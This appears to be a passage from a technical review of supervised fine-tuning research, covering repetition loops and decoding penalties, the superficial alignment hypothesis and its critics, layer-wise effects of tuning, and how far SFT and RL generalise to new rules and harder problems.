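With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher assigns probability 0.70 to the correct step and 0.30 to the easy one, which is to restate the problem. The student also assigns 0.30 to the easy step, but it divides the other 0.70 equally among five candidates it cannot distinguish, so each gets 0.14. Under greedy decoding, the teacher takes the correct step, while the student restates the problem, returns to the same decision and restates it again. At this value of p, three indistinguishable steps would be enough to cause the loop, since each would get about 0.23, which is still less than 0.30.

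To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter model on a path-finding puzzle with the same numbers. Five paths leave a central point and only one reaches the goal. The example walks move forward with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the trained model often shuttled between the start and the centre, and it reached the goal in 5.5% of puzzles, where picking a path at random would give 20%. With shorter paths, which make the right choice easier to learn, the looping disappeared. (These are corrected figures. The first version of the experiment failed to mask padding tokens, and the affected models had to be retrained.)

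A second version of the puzzle produced loops even though no step was hard to learn. The example walks followed one of the five paths at random and started again after a wrong one. The trained model gave each path nearly the right probability, but its small errors persisted across visits, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same wrong path. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 44% of puzzles, while random sampling reached it in about 99%.

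Pipis and colleagues also added a few examples consisting only of loops to the first puzzle's training data. One such example in a thousand was enough to make the probability of continuing rise towards 1 once the model had begun to loop, though its behaviour early in a walk hardly changed.

### Small base models and templated data

None of these experiments tuned a small base model for many epochs on templated data, so the implications for that case are inference. Suppose every training answer consists of several points, each beginning "It is also worth considering". That opening is easy to learn because it never changes. The point that should follow it depends on the request, and a small model may not distinguish requests well enough to choose it. By the reasoning of Proposition 3.1, the opening would then keep its full probability, while the probability of what follows would be split among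 the possible points. After each point the template leads back to the same opening, and greedy decoding could then pick the same point again.

By this reasoning, a template whose parts each occur once, such as a greeting, an answer and a closing line, should be much less risky, because nothing in it leads back to an earlier part. Rep-2, the measure Li and colleagues used, fits this distinction because it counts repeats within one text, so a phrase that opens ten thousand different answers doesn't raise it.

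In the closest measured case, Li and Liu tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 3,500 synthetic examples, all of the same type. On synthetic test inputs, the model could repeat a single sentence pattern until it reached its output limit. Looping can therefore occur after only one epoch of training on uniform data, but this model was already instruction-tuned and had 7 billion parameters.

More epochs could make looping worse by strengthening the template, but the measurements are mixed. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tuned base models on long reasoning examples. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch and about 89% after 32. An unfinished response isn't necessarily a loop, and the study's examples were varied, so the result may not apply to templates. With the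 number of updates held constant, the average accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% with 8 epochs and fell to 12% with 128 epochs on a much smaller set of examples.

A developer can test for looping with a particular dataset by saving the model after each epoch and generating a few hundred greedy answers from each version. The requests should include some that are difficult and some that don't fit the template. If none of 300 answers loops, the true rate for such requests is probably below 1%.

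### Temperature and top-p

Raising the temperature makes the model less likely to take the same step every time. In the worked example, the student takes the easy step 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 30% of the time at 1. However, it takes the correct step only 14% of the time at a temperature of 1, and no temperature can raise this above one in six, because the six options become equally likely as the temperature rises. The model therefore loops less but still takes unnecessary steps. In a version of the path puzzle whose example walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model's walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with the 25 a perfect learner would need. The OpenThinker3 students also wrote longer responses than their teacher, even at temperatures where they almost never looped.

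Top-p sampling can make an existing loop impossible to leave. With a threshold of 0.9, the software discards every alternative once the next token in the loop has a probability of 0.9 or more. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call this position locked. They fed repeated passages to eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Under top-p, between 71% and 100% of the passages were still locked at every position at the end of the test. Sampling from all tokens never locks a loop, but the model can still take too long to escape. At a temperature of 0.6 without top-p, Qwen3-4B looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 responses, compared with 59 with its recommended settings.

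### Repetition penalties and DRY

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that the text already contains. Hewitt and colleagues included one in the hand-written rules they used to make a base model follow instructions. A fixed penalty may be too weak to end an established loop, because self-reinforcement keeps raising the scores of the repeated tokens. Subtracting 1 from the score of every used token only raises the locking threshold from 0.90 to about 0.96. A penalty that grows with each use does end loops, but it also suppresses words that the answer needs. In Chen and Wang's tests on lists, tables and other structured output, Llama-3.1-8B produced 43% of the requested items with a small penalty of this kind, down from 66%.

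DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", penalises a token only if it would extend an exact copy of earlier text. With the default settings the penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and 13.1 for seven. Matching restarts at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk to protect formatting. DRY is therefore weaker on structured output such as JSON, where these characters are frequent and keep matches short. In Chen and Wang's tests of six models, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between such characters.

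Chen and Wang propose a count term, which instead penalises a token according to how many times it has already followed the same 24 tokens. They compared the methods on 1,800 structured responses from five models:

| Method | Responses with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 | Baseline |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
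| DRY with count term | 34 | 0 | About the same as DRY |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 | About the same as baseline |

DRY probably lowers accuracy because mathematical derivations reuse expressions constantly. However, its developers, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, report in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) that it halved the loop rate of two models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, while scores on tests that included school mathematics stayed within normal variation. Chen and Wang used much smaller models, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone tests that directly, a developer with a small model should measure accuracy with DRY on and off.

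DRY also interferes with repetition the user has asked for. Success on requests to copy a sentence or repeat a chorus fell from over 90% to about 10%. DRY detects only exact matches, so it does not stop a model from restating an idea in new words.

### Changing the training or the student

Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training in 2020. It adds a term to the loss that lowers the probability of tokens already in the text, so the model learns to avoid repeating them. When Li and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, rep-2 fell modestly, from 47% to 37%, without worsening perplexity. Xu and colleagues object that it penalises useful repetition, such as names, along with loops. Their alternative, DITTO, trains on artificially repeated sentences and teaches the model to make each further copy less probable. Li and colleagues found that DITTO had only a small effect, with a rep-2 of 44%,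 though rep-2 also counts the short repeats that DITTO is meant to leave alone.

Deduplication removes near-copies of whole examples from a dataset, but not repetition within an example. Running a loop detector over the teacher's responses takes little compute and may help more. In the path puzzle, one looping example in a thousand made loops much harder to escape. At that rate, a set of 10,000 would contain ten looping examples.

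More varied data should help most if it varies at the points where the model has to choose its next step. Pipis and colleagues changed the second path puzzle so that the example walks were slightly less likely to revisit a path already tried. The trained model then stopped looping under greedy decoding and solved every puzzle. For instruction data, the equivalent would be answers that move on to a new point, or try another method after one fails. Pipis and colleagues also suggest adding short hints to teacher responses at the steps where the student's loss is high. Neither idea has results yet on a real language model.

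A larger student addresses the learning errors more directly, but is more expensive to train and run. In the AIME results, OpenThinker3's loop rate fell from 30% at 1.5 billion parameters to 10% at 7 billion. The gains diminish with size, however. Li and colleagues found that repetition in OPT, an older family of models, dropped sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, with a good deal remaining at 66 billion. A larger model also still has gaps in its knowledge, and experiments by Ivgi and colleagues suggest that it will more often fill them with invented facts, which are harder to notice than a loop.

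## How little a base model has to change to follow instructions

Two of the three hand-written rules that Hewitt and colleagues used to make a base model follow instructions deal with stopping and repetition. The superficial alignment hypothesis may explain why such simple rules work at all. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) state in *LIMA* that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (their word for instruction tuning and similar training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If the hypothesis is right, a base model can already write a good answer, along with many other kinds of text, and tuning makes it produce the answer, so a small set of examples should be enough.

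### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts with responses, totalling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of research tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on this set for 15 epochs. Perplexity on held-out answers rose during training even though the quality of the model's answers improved, so they chose a version of the model by reading its answers to 50 other prompts.

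Crowd workers compared the model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. In the comparison with GPT-4, they preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which text-davinci-003 had generated. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and judged that 44 met the prompt's requirements and half were excellent.

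More data of the same kind didn't help. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers stayed flat. Filtering the examples for quality raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. But a few examples of a missing format made a large difference. LIMA's original data had no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test chats. After they added 30 conversations and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model to converse from nothing, so the result supports the hypothesis.

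### Where base and tuned models choose different tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

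The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer. They usually agreed on factual words. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, for example, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first.

This comparison makes the models look more alike than they would if each wrote its own answer, because the base model always continues from the chat model's words. If they disagreed at a random 22.3% of positions, a base model writing alone would first depart from the chat model's answer at about the fourth or fifth token. In practice it would usually depart sooner, since disagreements cluster at the start. A small number of differences can also be hard to find. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which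 moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

Lin and colleagues therefore tested whether a prompt could produce the differences without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful, honest assistant and three worked examples before the user's request, 1,011 tokens in all. The example answers deliberately start with an engaging restatement of the question, often continue with a numbered list, and end with a short summary. GPT models scored the answers to 1,000 instructions from one to five on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table gives the average scores.

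| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Examples with plain answers raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18, so most of the improvement came from the style of the examples and the description of the assistant. Some of the improvement may reflect the graders' bias towards that style, since Lin and colleagues modelled it on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used the same two models as graders. Lin and colleagues also caution that models may still need training for coding, mathematics and agent tasks.

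### Training on answers without questions

Ordinary SFT could teach a model both what a good response looks like and which response belongs to which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues removed the second by deleting the instructions from LIMA's data (1,030 examples, including the conversations) and training on the responses alone. They then had a language model compare each resulting model's greedily decoded answers with those of the same base model tuned on the complete examples, and corrected the results for length.

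| Base model | Wins without tuning | Wins after training on responses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | 4.7% | 43.7% |

Equally good models would each win 50% of comparisons, so the instructions added fairly little. Hewitt and colleagues also took random pairs of examples and checked whether a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the other instruction's response. The base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Pretraining had evidently already taught both base models to match responses to instructions, which may explain why the instructions added so little.

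A base model can rank responses well and still not answer a request, because other kinds of text are more probable than any response. Suppose that after a request, the model gives a relative weight of 1 to the right answer, 0.1 to an answer to something else and 50 to another request. The right answer then has a probability of about 2%. If training on responses makes all answers 1,000 times more likely relative to other text, the weights become 1,000, 100 and 50, and the right answer's probability rises to 87%.

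Hewitt and colleagues also checked two simpler explanations. The words "user" and "assistant" in the template might have cued the behaviour, but replacing them with neutral labels lowered the win rate only to 41.8%. Some responses also begin by restating the question, so the training data would still contain those instructions. After the researchers used a model to find and rewrite 99 such responses, OLMo's win rate was almost unchanged at 43.3%.

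### Poems, arithmetic and chess

The responses don't have to resemble a general assistant's either. Hewitt and colleagues tuned the same base models on one narrow task at a time, with instructions included, and again measured how often they beat the version tuned on LIMA:

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
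| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

These models still lost most comparisons, but they answered general questions far better than the base models did. Their answers kept traces of the training task. When asked how the US states got their names, the recipe model began with a hyphen, as its recipes do, and then gave a fairly coherent answer. The arithmetic model answered general requests in ordinary prose but tended to end with four hash signs and a number, which mark the final answer in its training data. It used the full arithmetic style only for requests that resembled its training problems.

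The model fine-tuned on chess games answered almost every instruction with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because games begin with one of very few moves, which makes the start of a response highly predictable. Synthetic data whose answers all open with the same phrase could carry a similar risk.

A developer who tunes a base model only to write code may therefore end up with a general chatbot, and Hewitt and colleagues advise testing it as one. The same result is a problem for anyone who wants the trained behaviour to appear everywhere, because these models mostly gave ordinary answers to unfamiliar requests.

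### Three hand-written rules

If such different datasets all produce instruction following, the necessary change may be simple. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues left Llama-2-7B untouched and multiplied its probabilities by those of a small set of rules:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here w is a candidate for the next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, which makes the final probabilities add up to 1. The rules give each token a score, and the usual formula turns the scores into probabilities. A token with a score of s becomes eˢ times as likely relative to a token with a score of zero. The rules are:

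1. After n tokens of the answer, add 15n/250 to the end token's score.
2. Change the scores of 15 tokens at every step. Words such as "I", "We", "What" and "should" lose between 3 and 6 points, as do characters from the chat template. Formatting characters and the exclamation mark gain 1.
3. Subtract 1.5 from every token that the answer already contains.

After 100 tokens, the end token has a score of 6, which multiplies its weight by about 400. If the base model gives it a probability of 0.001 at that point, the first rule alone raises that probability to about 0.29. After 200 tokens, the factor is about 163,000. None of the answers reached 250 tokens, so the rules would not be useful for long reports.

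With all three rules, the model beat the LIMA-tuned version in 24.4% of comparisons, about as often as the best narrowly trained model did. It won 10.4% without the end-token rule, 14.3% without the repetition penalty, and 16.3% without the fixed changes. The researchers had adjusted the rules and their weights by trial and error on a separate set of 56 instructions. The experiment shows that a simple change can be enough, though finding one took some knowledge of how base models fail.

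### Measuring the change in bits

LIMA's argument counts training examples, URIAL's counts prompt tokens, and research on LoRA counts trained parameters. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert all three into the same unit. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. When the program can use a model's weights, this becomes

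$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

where T is the task, δ the score to reach, θ the model's weights, P a program that can read them, and len(P) its length in bits. In these terms, the hypothesis claims that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model and only a short one with it.

No algorithm can compute this minimum in general. The researchers therefore wrote programs of three kinds and measured their lengths and scores:

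- A data program contains compressed training examples. It fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- A parameter program contains the numbers of a trained adapter, such as LoRA's.
- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt, with a few examples and sometimes an explanation of the task.

The length includes the Python script but not the software libraries it uses. The base model does the compression, so text to which it assigns high probability takes very few bits.

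A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Without adaptation, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and their script alone takes 3,704 bits, which would leave about 650 of the 4,358 for the prompt. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Higher scores needed longer programs, first with training examples and then with adapters. On IFEval, the models reached their best scores with programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes.

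After full post-training, much shorter programs were enough to reach these scores. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. Once the model was post-trained, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits barely changed either score. Post-training had included the training data for both benchmarks, though, which probably explains part of the change.

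All of these lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. They show that a 545-byte program can take a model to 72.2%, but not that the pretrained model needs 5 million bits for its best score. A better search might shorten that program and narrow the gap between the two versions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, because they see no principled place to put one.

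### Skills that keep improving with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of one kind of task, such as mathematics, coding or questions that need several steps. Scores rose roughly as a power law,

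$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where P is the score, D the number of examples and b a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. The law has to fail eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the scores were still climbing where LIMA's ratings had been flat.

The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. Llama-3-8B showed a similar trend on GSM1k, a newer set of problems like those in GSM8K, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the trend.

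A result from Raghavendra and colleagues raises doubts about how LIMA and URIAL were evaluated. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the maths-tuned model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using LIMA's grading instructions, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned model 0.24%. On multi-step factual questions, however, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model.

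Human raters can be misled too. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, the tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, regardless of how much of this data they were trained on. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, the best model copied ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

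Gudibande and colleagues present this as a warning about imitation, but it also supports LIMA's claim that knowledge comes from pretraining. Using a larger base model improved results more than adding conversations did. But training on a narrow set of 6,000 generated question-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, a factual benchmark, greatly improved the models' performance on that benchmark.

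Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether SFT can help a model use facts introduced only after pretraining. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. When the prompt included the relevant event, the base model answered 34% of the two-step questions correctly, and a version tuned on older multi-step questions answered 71%. A version tuned on LIMA scored 48%, so part of the gain came from learning to answer questions. The rest could have come from better reasoning or from familiarity with the step-by-step format, which the test also used.

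Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the original hypothesis never specified a target score. A task can need very little information for a good score and far more for an excellent one. They brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs did little better. Their results are therefore compatible with the power law. Part of the dispute is about wording. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a small set could "sufficiently" tune a model, while their critics tested whether it could bring performance to its limit. None of these experiments settles whether the extra examples teach new reasoning or make the model apply what it already has more reliably, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both.

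### Which layers have to change

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, give "superficial" a stricter meaning. They froze all of the base Llama-2 except its output layer, which turns the network's final internal state into token scores, and trained that layer to reproduce the chat version's probabilities. A new output layer can replace one word with another, but it can't change how the network combines information from earlier tokens. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

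| Version | GSM8K accuracy | Truthful and informative answers | Unsafe-answer score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 34% | 0.66 |
| Base with URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 0.07 |
| Tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 42% | 0.84 |
| Base with new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 |
| Official chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 |

The new output layer reproduced all of the chat version's improvement in safety. Averaged over the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, it reproduced 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. In a problem about the total cost of several dozen pastries, the base model only added the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it worked out each cost correctly but made a mistake in adding $204, $160 and $330, and got $894. The chat version followed the same steps and got the correct total, $694.

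Tuning on LIMA made the model less safe. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples show the assistant declining a harmful request, so the model probably learned to help with requests in general, including harmful ones. A developer who starts from a small dataset needs to include enough refusals.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a superficial change doesn't have to be confined to the output layer. When they tried the method on Olmo3-7B, it produced neither short programs nor high accuracy. An output layer also has many more parameters than a typical set of LoRA adapters. The experiment by Chen and colleagues does show that Llama-2's chat training changed more than the choice of words, but that training included reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

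Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, avoided that problem by choosing OLMo2 and Mistral models that had an SFT-only version. The base and tuned versions had nearly identical internal states until the last few layers. In OLMo2-32B, a similarity score with a maximum of 1 stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-13B themselves, its attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

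The layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. OLMo2-7B scored 28% on GSM8K with LoRA on all layers, and 37.5% with LoRA on only one fifth of them, away from both ends of the network. Training only the last fifth lowered OLMo2-1B's score from 19% to 13.5%, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that changes near the output are not enough for mathematics.

The advantage of training middle layers shrank to three points in the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. With LoRA on all layers, the 32-billion-parameter model scored only 29%, barely more than the 7-billion one, so the training settings may not have suited either model. Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between base and tuned models, but in the example they give, the score on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.003. These results are too little evidence to justify leaving adapters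 off the outer layers by default.

### What the base models had already seen

Any of these results would be less surprising if the pretraining text included instruction data. Lin and colleagues say that Llama-2 and Mistral were pretrained without such data, but Hewitt and colleagues' second hand-written rule gives some reason to doubt this. It lowers the scores of "I", "We" and "should" because base models used these words to refuse requests for no good reason. Such refusals may come from chatbot transcripts in the pretraining text.

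The best evidence against this explanation is that OLMo-7B-Feb2024, which was trained without deliberately added instruction data, improved about as much as Llama-2-7B in the same experiments. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also took their pretrained models from the end of the first training stage, before the midtraining in which Olmo 3 received much of its instruction data.

Ordinary web pages also contain questions followed by answers, so any model trained on them has had some exposure to the format. Kodama and Oda's experiments showed that the amount of exposure still matters, so a thousand fine-tuning examples may be enough for one base model and too few for another of the same size.

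## Performance on tasks unlike the training examples

No dataset covers every request a model will meet, so a developer needs to know how far the trained behaviour carries. That depends on how the new request differs from the examples. Take an assistant that has learned to ask before it deletes a user's only copy of a file:

| Kind of novelty | A new case |
|---|---|
| New wording | The user writes "disk is stuffed, sort it out" instead of asking for free space |
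| New task | The user wants an email sent to 400 customers, which the assistant can't undo either |
| Changed rule | The instructions for this machine allow deletion without asking |
| Greater difficulty | The deletion happens in the ninth step of a long script |

A model can cope with one of these and fail at the next, so a result about one kind says little about the others.

Tasks unlike the fine-tuning examples are usually called "out-of-distribution", although pretraining may have covered them. If an assistant asks before sending a mass email, it may have learned a general rule about irreversible actions from SFT, or it may have learned caution from web pages about mass mailings during pretraining. Testing the model on the same tasks before fine-tuning helps to distinguish these explanations. It also shows whether a failure is new, because SFT can damage abilities the model already had.

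A fine-tuned model can score higher on new tasks just because it has learned the answer format. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a 770-million-parameter model on up to 756 language tasks and tested it on 119 others. On new classification tasks, the untuned model gave exactly the right answer 13% of the time. After training on one example per task, it did so 43% of the time, about the same as picking at random from the permitted labels (42.6%). The tuning had mostly taught the model to answer with a valid label, which it did 97% of the time, up from 27%. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so some of the later gain came from more than formatting.

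### A changed rule in two games

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that SFT generalises poorly. It compares SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks whose rules the researchers could change.

In the first task, the model sees four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The second task is street navigation, which used compass commands such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule, so the model only had to apply it.

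Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B an initial round of SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. Each task had a text version and an image version. These are the scores under the changed rules:

| Test | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
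| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures measure accuracy on individual steps, not whole routes. Before the extra SFT, the model already chose the right relative direction four times in five, so the fall to 1.3% means it lost an ability it had. In the card game, RL added only three or four percentage points, and the model still failed on about 85% of hands.

The researchers also changed the visual input but kept the rules the same. After training on black cards, success on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT. After training on New York streets, success on a test set of routes in cities around the world rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT. The second test set has only 18 routes, so SFT's decline there is a difference of one route.

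The card results are harder to interpret because the test allowed retries, which the model had practised only in RL. During RL, a checker flagged wrong equations and let the model try again, whereas the SFT examples showed only a correct first answer. Practice at revising clearly helped, since RL improved the changed-rule score by 0.5 points when the model had one attempt and by 6 points when it had ten. Chu and colleagues therefore tried SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and the checker's messages, but performance under the new rule still declined.

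The card test also changed two things at once. Every test hand contained a face card, which counted as a number above 10, and the model had never had to calculate with such numbers in training. A failure could therefore come from ignoring the new rule or from harder arithmetic.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested changes in the rules separately from changes in difficulty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

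Lin and colleagues first reproduced the failure by training Qwen on correct Sokoban moves with one fixed prompt. The model solved 98% of puzzles when the moves were called "up", "down", "left" and "right", but none when the prompt renamed them 1 to 4. When they kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the old move names, it solved 93%. The model could still play, but it had learned to ignore the list of moves because that part of the prompt had never changed during training.

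The remedy was to change it. For each training example, Lin and colleagues drew four random words, and the prompt explained which word meant which direction. Qwen then solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar move names, though its score on the original version slipped to 91%. In the card game they varied the values of the face cards in the same way. Qwen's results there show what variety can and can't do:

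| Training data | Original rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61% | 23% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 78% | 71% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Worked reasoning | 95% | 90% | 86% | 80% | 26% |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 96% | 93% | 89% | 84% | 29% |
| RL | 93% | 80% | 80% | 69% | 22% |

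Varying the rules in the training examples raised accuracy from 23% to 71% when the new rule involved only familiar numbers. It barely improved accuracy on the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, where the face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Improving accuracy on that rule required examples with the reasoning written out. So part of the original card result was due to the difficulty of the task.

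After training on worked reasoning with one fixed prompt, Qwen solved 73% to 80% of Sokoban puzzles when letters or numbers replaced the move names, but only 22% when an arbitrary mixture of symbols did. Adding varied prompts to the training data raised all three success rates to at least 97%.

SFT scores higher than RL in these figures, but the comparison favours SFT. Lin and colleagues first trained a Qwen3-8B model with RL on the same tasks, then used only its correct answers as the worked solutions for SFT. Their RL run on Llama was a weak baseline for Sokoban, scoring just 43% on the original puzzles. On five cards, where Llama's RL run had gone well, RL scored 37% and the best SFT version 23%. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on these same tests, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

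In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found a larger lead for RL over SFT when test problems were harder than the training examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, using either SFT on solutions that included checking and correction, or RL. Both versions scored above 90% on three-digit by five-digit problems. With a six-digit second number, SFT dropped to 49% while RL stayed at 90%. With a nine-digit second number, SFT scored 0% and RL scored 34%.

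Zhao and colleagues trace much of the gap to what happens after a wrong answer. Let s be the chance that an attempt is right and w the chance that the model rejects a wrong attempt and tries again. If it always accepts a right answer, their formula reduces to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{s}{1-(1-s)\,w}$$

If 20% of a model's attempts are right and it retries whenever it rejects an answer, it ends up right 33% of the time if it rejects half its wrong answers, and 20% if it rejects none. On the harder problems, the RL model still rejected roughly half its wrong answers, while the SFT model wrote phrases such as "Let me recompute" but kept nearly all of its wrong answers. The SFT model's first attempts also lost accuracy faster than the RL model's as problems got harder. Zhao and colleagues blame the SFT loss, because a long solution has hundreds of tokens of working for each decision to stop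 or retry. This is one model on one kind of arithmetic, but it is a good reason not to assume that training on worked reasoning lets a model handle harder problems.

### Training length, data quality and model size

The tests so far stay within a single game or operation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between subjects in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct final answers, and tested the models on programming, science and instruction following.

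After one epoch, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved greatly at mathematics, but some of its other scores had barely moved and some had fallen. Stopping there would have supported the view that SFT doesn't transfer to other tasks. Over eight epochs, most of the other scores rose above the base model's. Answers were longest when performance was worst and shortened as it recovered, so response length is a useful sign of whether training has gone far enough.

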